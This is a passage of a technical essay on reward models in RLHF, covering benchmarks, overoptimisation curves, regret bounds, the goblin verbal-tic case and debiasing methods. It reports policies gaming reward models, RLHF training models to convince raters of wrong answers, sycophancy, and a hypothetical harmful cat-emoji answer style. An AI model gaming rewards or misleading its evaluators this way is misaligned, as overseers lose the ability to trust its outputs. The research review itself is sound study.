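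Unlike pairs, the ties section can test whether a reward model scores every right answer above any wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another. For example, "Name a colour of the rainbow" has seven right answers. To do well, the reward model needs a gap between the scores of right and wrong answers that is wider than the spread among the right ones. A reward model that strongly favoured "red" would push a policy towards always giving that answer, even though "green" is also right.

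Reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Part of the drop comes from the change from two candidate responses to four. A reward model that scores the correct response above any given wrong one 95% of the time will score it above all three at least 85% of the time, so this change can explain up to ten points for the best models. The rest must come from the test material, including new sections such as the one on precise instructions, where the leading model got only 66%.

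### Preferences that change with the prompt

Some users want a formal answer and others a chatty one, and a good reward model should favour the style each user wants. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests for this, whereas RM-Bench treats style as a distraction. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote a separate prompt for each response, intended to fit only that response. For the task of defining armed robbery, a terse, formal response is paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one with a request to explain the term to teenagers at a safety workshop.

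Each of the four responses is right for exactly one of the four prompts, so a reward model that ignored the prompt and always favoured the same response would be right once in four. A reward model that was insensitive to style would also be right once in four, even though it might do very well on RM-Bench's hard pairs.

Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models. The most accurate at picking the right response out of four was a large Qwen model that ranks all the candidates at once, with 49.3%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model that scores each response, reached 49.2%. The Skywork model scores 78.4% on RewardBench 2, which mostly uses the same four-way format.

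They also wrote two paraphrases of each prompt and checked whether the ranking of the four responses stayed the same. The Skywork model kept the same ranking 58% of the time and the Qwen model only 16%, so two reward models with almost the same accuracy can differ greatly in reliability. Here too, consistency alone is weak evidence that a reward model is good, because one that ignored the prompt would score 100%.

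Language models generated all the prompts and responses in RMGAP, and people inspected only a fifth of the tasks. A score of 49% would be poor if people picked the intended response 95% of the time, but less so if they picked it 70% of the time.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Score of a leading reward model | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 50% | 95% or more | March 2025 |
| RM-Bench, all pairs | 50% | 70.1% | October 2024 |
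| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 50% | 46.6% | October 2024 |
| RewardBench 2 | 25% for most prompts | 84.1% | 2025 |
| RMGAP, pairs | 50% | 70.0% | May 2026 |
| RMGAP, one of four | 25% | 49.3% | May 2026 |

Different benchmarks can rank the same reward models differently. The Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scores 84.1% on RewardBench 2, almost six points higher than the Qwen version, but the Qwen version scores two points higher on RMGAP's pairs.

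### What the network encodes

These benchmarks all measure the score a reward model gives. *Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) instead tests the internal representation from which the model computes that score. Its benchmark, MRMBench, freezes the reward model and trains a small classifier on that representation to predict six properties of a response: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The best reward model tested averaged 79.6% with two labels per property and 67.0% with three.

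The averages are hard to interpret. Five different reward models all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, as they would if the classifier always gave the most common label. A reward model can also encode correctness without using it, so the classifier may detect correctness even though training has failed to connect it to the score, which follows length instead. MRMBench would be most useful beside a test like RM-Bench, to show whether a reward model that scores the wrong answer higher had not represented the mistake or had represented it but given it too little weight.

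### Contamination

A reward model's benchmark score is inflated if its training data included test material. For example, a reward model that gets 70% of fresh pairs right will score 76% if a fifth of the benchmark's pairs were in its training data and it learned them perfectly. RM-Bench and RMGAP use new responses to prompts from public test sets, so a reward model may have been trained on the prompts but not on the pairs. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues chose human prompts that were unpublished at the time and checked for overlap with 20 common evaluations. That protection weakens once a benchmark is public, because later developers can train on it, deliberately or not.

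Even if no test data leaks into training, benchmark scores can rise if developers keep whichever version of their reward model does best. On RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts according to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the best of 20 versions that are all truly 90% accurate would score only about one point too high by luck. The greater danger is that developers gradually select for the benchmark's quirks, such as the boxed answers in its maths section.

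There are signs that developers may have optimised their reward models for the first version of RewardBench. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions were less closely correlated for other developers' models than for their own, and suggest this optimisation as a possible reason. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* also reports that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were correlated with worse results after RLHF.

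### Benchmark labels with the raters' errors

A reward model that copies raters' shared mistakes can score higher than one that tracks quality if the test labels come from the same kind of rater as the training labels. This can happen on a clean, unseen benchmark as well as on held-out data. Balancing the benchmark's response pairs for length doesn't help if the raters who labelled them favour length.

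The newer benchmarks partly avoid this by not relying on raters' preferences. Liu and colleagues checked maths against known answers and code with unit tests. For chat, the researchers tried to put an error in the wrong answer and people checked that it was there, which is much easier than finding an error nobody has pointed out. Malik and colleagues used short programs to check whether responses followed precise instructions, and verified every maths item by hand.

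Labels for factual accuracy were kept only if two language models independently agreed on them, and the results were spot-checked. If both language models make the same factual error, the label will be wrong, and a reward model built on a similar network will probably make the same error and be marked correct.

Benchmark labels are most reliable when a script or a known answer can be used to check the response, but developers have the least need for a learned reward model on those tasks. Labelling advice or a long report reliably would take an expert a lot of time. GENIES avoids this problem by training on easy questions and testing on hard ones whose answers the researchers already know. But Clymer and colleagues point out that a language model could do well on every GENIES task by imitating human judgement, so success there may not extend to tasks that people can't judge.

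## What happens when a policy is optimised against the reward model

A benchmark tests a reward model on responses chosen independently of its scores. Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning favour responses that the reward model scores highly, so they select responses it overrates as well as good ones.

Optimisation is the hardest test of generalisation because it moves the reward model's inputs towards that model's mistakes, whereas a new benchmark changes the inputs independently of those mistakes. Past some point, the reward model's score may keep rising while quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

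### The curve that raters saw

Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarisation policies against one reward model, varying the weight of the KL penalty, and asked raters to compare each policy's summaries with the reference summaries. The raters' approval rose with light optimisation and fell with heavy optimisation, forming an inverted U when plotted against KL divergence. The reward model had predicted that approval would keep rising.

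The researchers blame the reward model's limited capacity and its training on a small number of comparisons from a fairly narrow range of summaries. But the problem also occurs with scores that aren't learned. When they used best-of-n to optimise ROUGE, a formula that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, quality peaked sooner than with the reward models, and at a much lower level.

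The policies also picked up the reward model's bias towards longer summaries. When raters improved a summary and made it shorter in the process, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Policies trained on these scores learned to write longer summaries. Most of their improvement in raters' judgements remained after controlling for length, which lowered the largest policy's win rate against the reference summaries by about five points, to roughly 65%.

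### Replacing the raters with a reward model

Drawing such a curve precisely takes a great many human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model instead of people. They defined quality as the score from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against each proxy and measured the quality of the policy's responses with the gold model.

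One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which response a small proxy with 12 million parameters scored highest as the number of candidates grew.

| Candidates | Highest-scoring response, in short | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
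| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With ten candidates, the proxy scored the right answer highest, but with 30 it scored a worse one highest. The gold model also makes mistakes, as in the last row, where it scored the pothole above the sponge.

### The fitted curves

Averaged over many prompts, the gold scores follow smooth curves. Gao and colleagues write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the one it started as, and set the starting policy's average gold score to zero. The curves that fitted best were

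best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The researchers fitted α and β separately for each method and each proxy. A larger α means more improvement for a given distance, and a larger β means that overoptimisation starts sooner. The second formula probably fails at distances very close to zero, where its slope approaches infinity.

For best-of-n, the distance follows from n alone. If a response scores higher than a fraction u of everything the policy might write, picking the best of n makes it n·u^(n−1) times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the selected responses gives

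KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 64 this is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). The next table combines this formula with the best-of-n curve, using invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 0.99 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

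The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. In the example, it peaks at about 150 samples and would return to zero at about 24 million. Taking too many samples therefore does fairly little harm, because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Training for too long with reinforcement learning is riskier. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a long run can move well past the peak.

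Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000. It then predicted new results up to n = 60,000 well, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data they had already seen.

They also found that a given KL divergence doesn't correspond to the same amount of optimisation in both methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence to reach a given gold score. When the researchers compared the methods by proxy score instead, the results were much more similar, though reinforcement learning peaked at a somewhat higher gold score.

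### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Gao and colleagues think that quality eventually falls mainly because the proxy's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the proxy's training data. Ordinary noise can't explain the fall, because if the errors were independent and normally distributed, part of every gain in score would be a real gain in quality.

In their example, longer answers are always better within the training data, so the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They had seen this in other experiments with InstructGPT, where optimised policies wrote very long answers to questions that called for short ones.

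### Size, data and later revisions

With the policy and the data fixed, larger proxies reached a higher peak gold score, and α and β changed smoothly with proxy size. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted proxies of every size, so a larger proxy helped only by lowering β.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did barely better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Adding new comparisons helped more than repeating old ones. Averaged over sizes, one pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655. There was also weak evidence that two proxies with the same held-out loss are equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size and amount of training data.

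Policy size seemed to matter little. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is the least secure result. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that it rests on only two policy sizes, and cites other work in which more capable agents often exploited badly specified rewards further, reaching higher proxy rewards and lower true ones.

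Later work has mostly extended the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a law that includes both the amount of preference data and the KL divergence. They tested it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies built on models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation. In their account, performance may either level off or get worse past a certain KL divergence.

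Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied overoptimisation in methods that train a policy on preference pairs with no separate reward model. These methods still overoptimise. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), at higher KL divergence the reward implied by such a policy departs significantly from what people want. A larger model seems to help here as well, since *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* reports that a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with 1 billion.

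### Low error and high regret

These curves describe averages in particular experiments. A theorem addresses what a low error can guarantee in general. Lukas Fluri, in *The perils of optimizing learned reward functions*, summarises the proof, which he worked out with five co-authors. They measure a policy by its regret:

regret = (best achievable quality − policy's quality) / (best achievable quality − worst achievable quality)

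Regret ranges from 0, the best possible, to 1, the worst. Does a reward model with a low average error on its training distribution always lead to a policy with low regret?

A policy optimised against a reward model with low average error need not behave well, as an example adapted from the research literature shows. Suppose a chatbot should refuse a dangerous request, so a refusal has a quality of 1 and any harmful answer a quality of 0. One style of harmful answer, which replaces every space with a cat emoji, appears in one in 1,000 training responses. The reward model scores every response correctly except those in this style, which it gives a 2.

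The reward model's average error is 0.002, and it ranks at least 99.8% of random pairs correctly, because only 0.2% of them contain a response with cat emoji. But a policy that maximises the score will always answer harmfully with cat emoji, and its regret is 1. The damage comes from the one kind of response where the error is large, as a pessimist about biased labels would predict.

Fluri and colleagues prove that if the training data gives every possible response some probability, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. However, the required error shrinks with the probability of the rarest response. In the example, the error would have to be no more than 0.001, and language models can write responses far rarer than one in 1,000.

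Rebalancing the data may not help either. Suppose the developer accepts an average error of 0.01, and there are 100 harmful styles that don't overlap. Their shares of the training data can't add up to more than one, so in any training distribution at least one style has a share of 1% or less. A large error on that style could go unnoticed, so no training distribution is safe under these conditions.

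In theory, a KL penalty doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the starting policy refuses 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise uses the cat-emoji style, and the penalty weight β is 1. If the reward model gives that style a score of 2, the ideal penalised policy uses it only 0.3% of the time. If the score were 12, the policy would use it 98% of the time. The reward model's accuracy would be the same, because a wrongly ranked pair counts as one error however large the gap between the scores. Fluri and colleagues prove a similar result for the Bradley–Terry model with a KL penalty, provided that every prompt has a bad response that the starting policy is sufficiently unlikely to write.

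The theorem shows that a disastrous reward model can pass the test, but it doesn't show that training tends to produce one. A network that has learned to mark down harmful answers in 99 styles may well do the same in a hundredth. Fluri says deep learning usually does better than the worst case, and leaves open how far these failures explain the ones developers see. Jailbreaks, which often use odd phrasing or rare languages, look like the kind of failure the theorem allows.

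### Whether accuracy predicts the policy

Developers want the reward model that will produce the better policy, and they usually choose by accuracy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) treats the difference between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it produces as already well known, and two earlier studies measured that difference.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same language model, each on data with a different share of labels flipped. They used each reward model in turn as the gold standard and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they optimised a policy against the proxy and calculated its gain as a share of what optimising directly against the gold model would have brought.

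More accurate proxies tended to produce better policies, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. But proxies with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies.

If a proxy's score were quality plus independent normal error, accuracy would settle the matter. The share of any gain in score that is a real gain in quality would be

real share = sin²(π × (accuracy − ½))

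where accuracy means agreement with true quality, not with raters. An accuracy of 65% would make 21% of the gain real, 75% would make half of it real, and 90% would make 90% of it real. Wen and colleagues worked out the same relationship numerically, and their best-of-n results included clear exceptions to it. With one gold model, quality hardly fell however far they optimised. With another, it fell for nearly every proxy, even though some of the proxies were about as accurate as in the first case.

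The choice of test pairs also mattered. Accuracy was most informative for best-of-n when the test paired middling responses with poor ones, while pairs of very good and middling responses were more informative for reinforcement learning. This makes sense because a strongly optimised policy seldom writes poor responses, so the reward model has to tell good ones apart. However, all ten reward models were the same network trained on labels with different amounts of random error, so the study provides little evidence about errors that raters share.

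Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, found another reason accuracy can mislead. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses the gaps between them. If all the responses a policy is likely to write score between 0.50 and 0.51, training has almost nothing to reinforce, even if the order is perfect. They prove that as the variance of these scores falls, the time needed to improve the policy grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −⅓. An eightfold cut in the variance at least doubles this lower limit.

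The experiments used a policy with 2.8 billion parameters and another reward model as the gold standard. Reward models were trained on different mixes of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. An additional, artificial reward model ranked all responses exactly as the gold model did, but its scores were closer together.

| Reward model | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
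|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's own responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfect order, squeezed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model, whose scores had been deliberately compressed, improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. On UltraFeedback, after one pass over the prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in gold score, while accuracy had a correlation of −0.51. The negative correlation is largely due to the artificial model, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge, and no developer would compress the scores on purpose. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the improvement, at 0.94.

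The third row is more worrying in practice because that reward model was right on 76% of the public pairs but only 59% of pairs from the policy it was supposed to guide. The researchers found that reward models of this kind worked poorly for training policies and tended to cause overoptimisation. In a separate experiment with four public reward models, the best one varied from policy to policy, so a single leaderboard can't identify the best reward model for every policy.

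Accuracy still matters. With longer training, the policies trained on imperfect reward models stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse. For best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

### Reward models that agree until someone optimises

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues trained several reward models on the same labels. The models performed about equally well on data like the training data, but gave very different scores to the responses that optimisation produced. A policy optimised against one model did not necessarily improve according to another.

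This suggests using an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models, for example by taking the average or the lowest. A poor response then scores highly only if most or all of the models overrate it. Ensembles reduced overoptimisation in the study, and they worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in later preference training. Razin and colleagues suggest that ensembles also help because a combined score is less likely to be nearly the same for every response.

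But the ensembles did not eliminate the problem, because every member made some of the same errors. If the labellers tended to prefer confident prose, for example, every member will probably score it higher too.

### The goblins

Most of these experiments used small models and artificial standards. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case from models in public use. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52% more often, usually in metaphors. The pattern grew stronger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced much of it to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

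The cause was a reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, the signal tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same task without those words. A playful metaphor is a reasonable sign of a playful style, but optimisation turned this modest scoring advantage into a verbal tic.

OpenAI applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but over training the tic also spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt, where mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion. Some of the policy's outputs then went into later supervised training data, which reinforced the tic. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and goblins appeared in its outputs even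 more often than in GPT-5.4's.

OpenAI does not say that this reward signal was trained on human preference labels. It mentions preference data only as one place where a policy's outputs might be reused. The case is therefore good evidence of what optimising against a slightly skewed score can do, but not of what reward models learn from raters. It also shows how such a skew can escape notice, because no evaluation got worse. Users and employees noticed the goblins because the word is odd, and slight overconfidence would have been much harder to spot.

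### Keeping optimisation within a safe range

Optimists can accept all of these results and reply that developers needn't optimise that far. Developers can stop early, penalise KL divergence from the initial policy, and collect fresh labels as the policy changes.

There is good evidence that stopping training early can avoid the downward half of the curve. Policies in both the human and the synthetic experiments improved before they got worse, and Razin and colleagues note that developers commonly train for only a few passes. Because the curves are smooth, it may also be possible to predict the peak. But finding the peak requires measuring quality, and the usual measure is raters' approval. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their study is that its set-up can't capture any difference between the labels and what people actually want.

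The gap between what people approve and what is correct can grow during training. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge answers to reading questions and programming problems. RLHF made the answers more convincing but not more often correct. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. A developer who tracked only approval would have seen steady progress and had no reason to stop. More careful checking might well have caught many of the errors, but ordinary raters are also short of time.

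The evidence for KL penalties is weaker. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, which stopping the run sooner would also have done. At a given distance from that point, the penalty raised the proxy score but didn't change the gold score. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds generally, the penalty is a convenient way to limit optimisation, but doesn't steer the policy towards responses that the reward model judges correctly.

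Fresh labels address the cause more directly, because they cover the responses that the policy has started to write. Gao and colleagues did not test this, but they derived what their curve implies. If the developer divides a distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each, the final gold score is

gold score = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The gain of k rounds over a single round is βd ln k. For a fixed distance d, going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from eight to 16. The formula assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that distances add up. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation, but that the gains shrink from round to round.

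As with invented citations, though, new labels correct only the errors that raters notice. They would help against absurdly long answers, but not against the convincing wrong answers in Jiaxin Wen's study, unless the raters had more time or better tools.

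## Whether scale and changes in training help

Larger networks or more labels may fix some of these failures. They should help if a reward model overvalues long answers because it can't yet recognise good ones, but not if the raters themselves overvalue long answers, since a better learner will reproduce the raters' bias more exactly.

### Fifteen million votes

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of scale using votes from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Each training pair consisted of two answers to the same question, and the answer with more net votes counted as preferred. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs, using each pair once. They measured preference loss on 12 test sets from other sources.

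StackExchange was chosen over Reddit and Quora as the source of training data because models trained on it did best on other data. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on the mathematics board scored 83.3% on RewardBench, against 84.4% for one trained on all of StackExchange. Much of what the model learned from votes on maths answers evidently carried over to chat and safety.

| Kind of test | What the reward model has to do | Effect of more training pairs |
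|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Reject answers with planted errors, or that are off-topic or incomplete | Loss fell steadily at every model size |
| Objective | Pick the answer that matches a known solution or passes a check | 72B improved on all six tests; 7B improved on two and got worse on some harder ones; 1.5B improved on none |
| Subjective | Predict the choices of Chatbot Arena users, trained annotators or GPT-4 | No improvement at any size |

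The adversarial and objective results support the optimists' view. Training on StackExchange votes did not help the 1.5-billion-parameter model on objective questions but helped the 72-billion-parameter model a lot, so the limit was the network's ability, not the labels. But careful people agree on the answers in these tests, and the voters are probably right about most such answers.

Length bias changed in a similar way. Early in training, the models ranked 82% of pairs correctly when the preferred answer was the longer one, but only 57% when it was the shorter one. With more data, accuracy kept rising on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred and held steady on the others. Scores became less correlated with length as the models and the data grew, though they remained more correlated with it than the raters' votes were. Scale therefore seems to reduce the length bias that reward models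 add to their raters' own.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the subjective results stayed flat because their models came to give style less weight, while the people and models who labelled the tests still took it into account. When they controlled for length and Markdown formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model moved ahead of the 7-billion-parameter one on the tests with human labels. But more training pairs still didn't help, and the control made little difference to the results for trained annotators. StackExchange voters and chatbot users may simply want different things, so predicting one group's preferences better need not help predict the other's.

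Training on the votes first still helped. After further training on about 7,000 comparisons from HelpSteer2, the 72-billion-parameter model picked the correct maths solution 77.2% of the time, against 69.9% for a model that had skipped the votes. With a dataset of about 800,000 comparisons instead, the gain fell to 3.7 points. The gains in predicting Chatbot Arena choices were smaller, at 1.9 and 0.8 points respectively. For subjective questions, the researchers expect better annotation to help more than additional forum data.

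### Checked and unchecked labels

Adding unchecked preference labels may help very little. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and trained eight reward models on the 26 million that passed their checks. On an early version of the collection, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the small starting set did not improve results, while adding checked pairs kept improving them. About 290,000 checked pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

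People first verified a small set of preference pairs. Language models then labelled more pairs, using similar human-verified examples as references, and the researchers concentrated on pairs like those the current reward model got wrong. After eight rounds, the reward models and language models filtered the remaining millions of pairs without human help.

In a separate experiment, the researchers varied what the human annotators had to work with.

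| What annotators had | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No new annotation (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| Also notes on the task and on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, code execution and other tools, under a full protocol | 74.2 |

The second row is close to ordinary preference labelling, and its gain of 0.4 points may only reflect differences in the quality of the pairs, which varied by up to 0.6 points across the three conditions. Those differences are too small to explain the gain of 3.2 points in the last row. Part of the apparent limit on learning from ratings therefore comes from how much raters can find out before they choose.

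The researchers also swapped the preferred and rejected responses in pairs that the checks had discarded, then added these pairs to the training data. This raised the best model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6, which implies that many of those public labels were reversed, at least by the benchmarks' standard.

The newer Skywork models were much less swayed by style. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, the earlier 8-billion-parameter model scored 49.3%, and its successor built on a Llama model of the same size scored 86.5%. Scores also rose with size among the Qwen versions trained on the new data, from 54.8% at 0.6 billion parameters to 70.1% at 8 billion. But at 8 billion parameters the Llama version scored 16 points higher than the Qwen version, so the choice of starting network mattered about as much as a thirteenfold increase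 in size.

The new Llama version also predicted 77.3% of Chatbot Arena choices, against 62.2% for its predecessor. WorldPM's flat results on those choices were therefore not the limit of what a reward model can predict. However, better prediction of users' votes does not always mean better judgement. In tests by Fein and colleagues, Skywork reward models still followed a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 43% of the time.

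### Learning from a weaker teacher

Can a capable network end up more accurate than whoever labelled its data? Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), with a small language model standing in for the raters. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, and compared it with the same large model trained on correct ones. Their measure was

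share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where the ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% right, the ceiling is 70% and the student reaches 65%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

On ordinary language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, the share recovered depended heavily on how weak the teacher was. Results were worst on reward modelling, which used the comparisons used to train ChatGPT. Students there usually recovered about a tenth of the gap, which in the example would mean reaching 61%.

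That result is discouraging for the idea that pretraining helps a reward model generalise correctly from bad labels, but the test was limited because the "correct" labels were themselves human preferences. The experiment therefore can't show whether a student model that avoids a small model's mistakes would also avoid mistakes that people share. Burns and colleagues warn that a large model might imitate human errors more easily, since its pretraining text is full of them.

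If a student's advantage comes from pretraining, preference training should disturb what the network already knows as little as possible. But the scoring layer starts with random weights, and the early updates through it can damage the representations beneath. GRM, a method that Yang and colleagues published in 2024, adds the scoring layer and also keeps the one that predicts words. In one version, the network learns to score pairs and to write the preferred response at the same time:

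total loss = (1 − α) × preference loss + α × text loss

where α sets how much the writing task counts. The developer then uses only the scoring layer. Yang and colleagues reported better accuracy on datasets unlike the training data, especially when they had few preference labels.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) applies a similar idea to weak-to-strong reward models that have to transfer to a new kind of preference. A weak reward model, trained in one domain, gives each pair of responses a probability, such as 70%, that one is better than the other, and the strong model is trained to match it. A second loss penalises the strong model when its internal representations of a response move away from those of a frozen copy of the original network. This method, called ANCHOR, is meant to preserve representations that might be useful in the new domain.

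Even so, if a network can represent both whether a claim is true and whether it sounds convincing, it will keep both representations under ANCHOR, and the teacher's probabilities may still favour claims that sound convincing over claims that are true.

### The part of a score that ignores the prompt

A reward model that relies on length can rank most training pairs correctly while hardly reading the prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, divide the gap between two scores into two parts:

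score gap = prompt-free gap + prompt-related gap

The prompt-free gap is the difference between the scores the model would give two responses without the prompt. The prompt-related gap is what the prompt adds to that difference. If a model scores a long answer 1.4 points above a short one, and would score it 1.2 points above without the prompt, only 0.2 points of the difference depend on the prompt.

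Ordinary training increases the total reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses, without distinguishing the part that depends on the prompt from the part that doesn't. Mao and colleagues estimate the prompt-free part during training and prioritise pairs where it is small. A pair whose preferred response is shorter usually qualifies, because a reward model that favours longer responses gives it a small or negative prompt-free gap. To score the preferred response higher in such a pair, the model has to use the prompt.

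The method was tested on two modified versions of a public dataset. In one, 80% of the preferred responses were longer than the rejected ones. The other included adversarial prompts, because a different prompt can reverse which of two responses is better. On both, the method reportedly learned more general preferences than ordinary training did.

The prompt-free and prompt-related parts don't correspond to surface cues and quality. A response that denies the Holocaust is bad under almost any prompt, and much of the penalty it should receive is therefore prompt-free. Sycophancy depends on what the user has said, so it belongs to the prompt-related part. The method should help with length, formatting and responses that don't address the question, but it could fail to reduce sycophancy.

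### Training on ties

A more direct way to make a cue worthless is to show the network pairs in which only the cue differs. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, develop this approach from an earlier paper by Moya and others, published the same year. Both concern direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO treats the change in a response's probability as its score,

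r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

and puts the gap between two such scores into the usual preference loss.

According to the earlier paper, DPO can learn a surface cue in two ways. The preferred responses may have more of the cue on average, or the cue may be correlated with real merits and get some of the credit for them. Both depend on what the training pairs are like, so collecting more pairs of the same kind does not remove either.

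To make a tie, a developer takes a preferred response and rewrites it so that the cue changes and the substance doesn't, for example by padding it. Each version then counts as the winner half of the time. If m is the gap between their scores, the average loss on the tie is

tie loss = −½[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

This is lowest when m, the gap between the versions' scores, is zero. The size of its gradient with respect to m is ½ tanh(|m|/2), which is 0.23 when the scores differ by one point, 0.38 when they differ by two, and zero when they are equal.

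A tie that the policy already scores equally therefore has no effect, so Moya and colleagues select the ties with the largest gaps between the two scores. This only requires running the model on both versions. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that no other method that uses only the gaps does better on average. A second method, which needs more computation, estimates each tie's effect on the policy's overall reliance on the cue. This is useful because some ties would increase that reliance. In simple models and in language models, both methods reduced reliance on the cue about as much as randomly chosen ties did, but with fewer ties.

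The theory assumes that raters' choices depend only on substance. If raters themselves like length, ties weaken the bias without removing it. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good responses 62% of the time. The reward model then learns to score the longer response 0.49 points higher. Adding one tie for each such pair lowers the average to 56% and the gap to 0.24, and adding three lowers the gap to 0.12. The correction comes from the developer's decision that padding is worth nothing. The developer also has to know which cue to vary and be able to vary it without changing anything else.

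### Reweighting the pairs a developer already has

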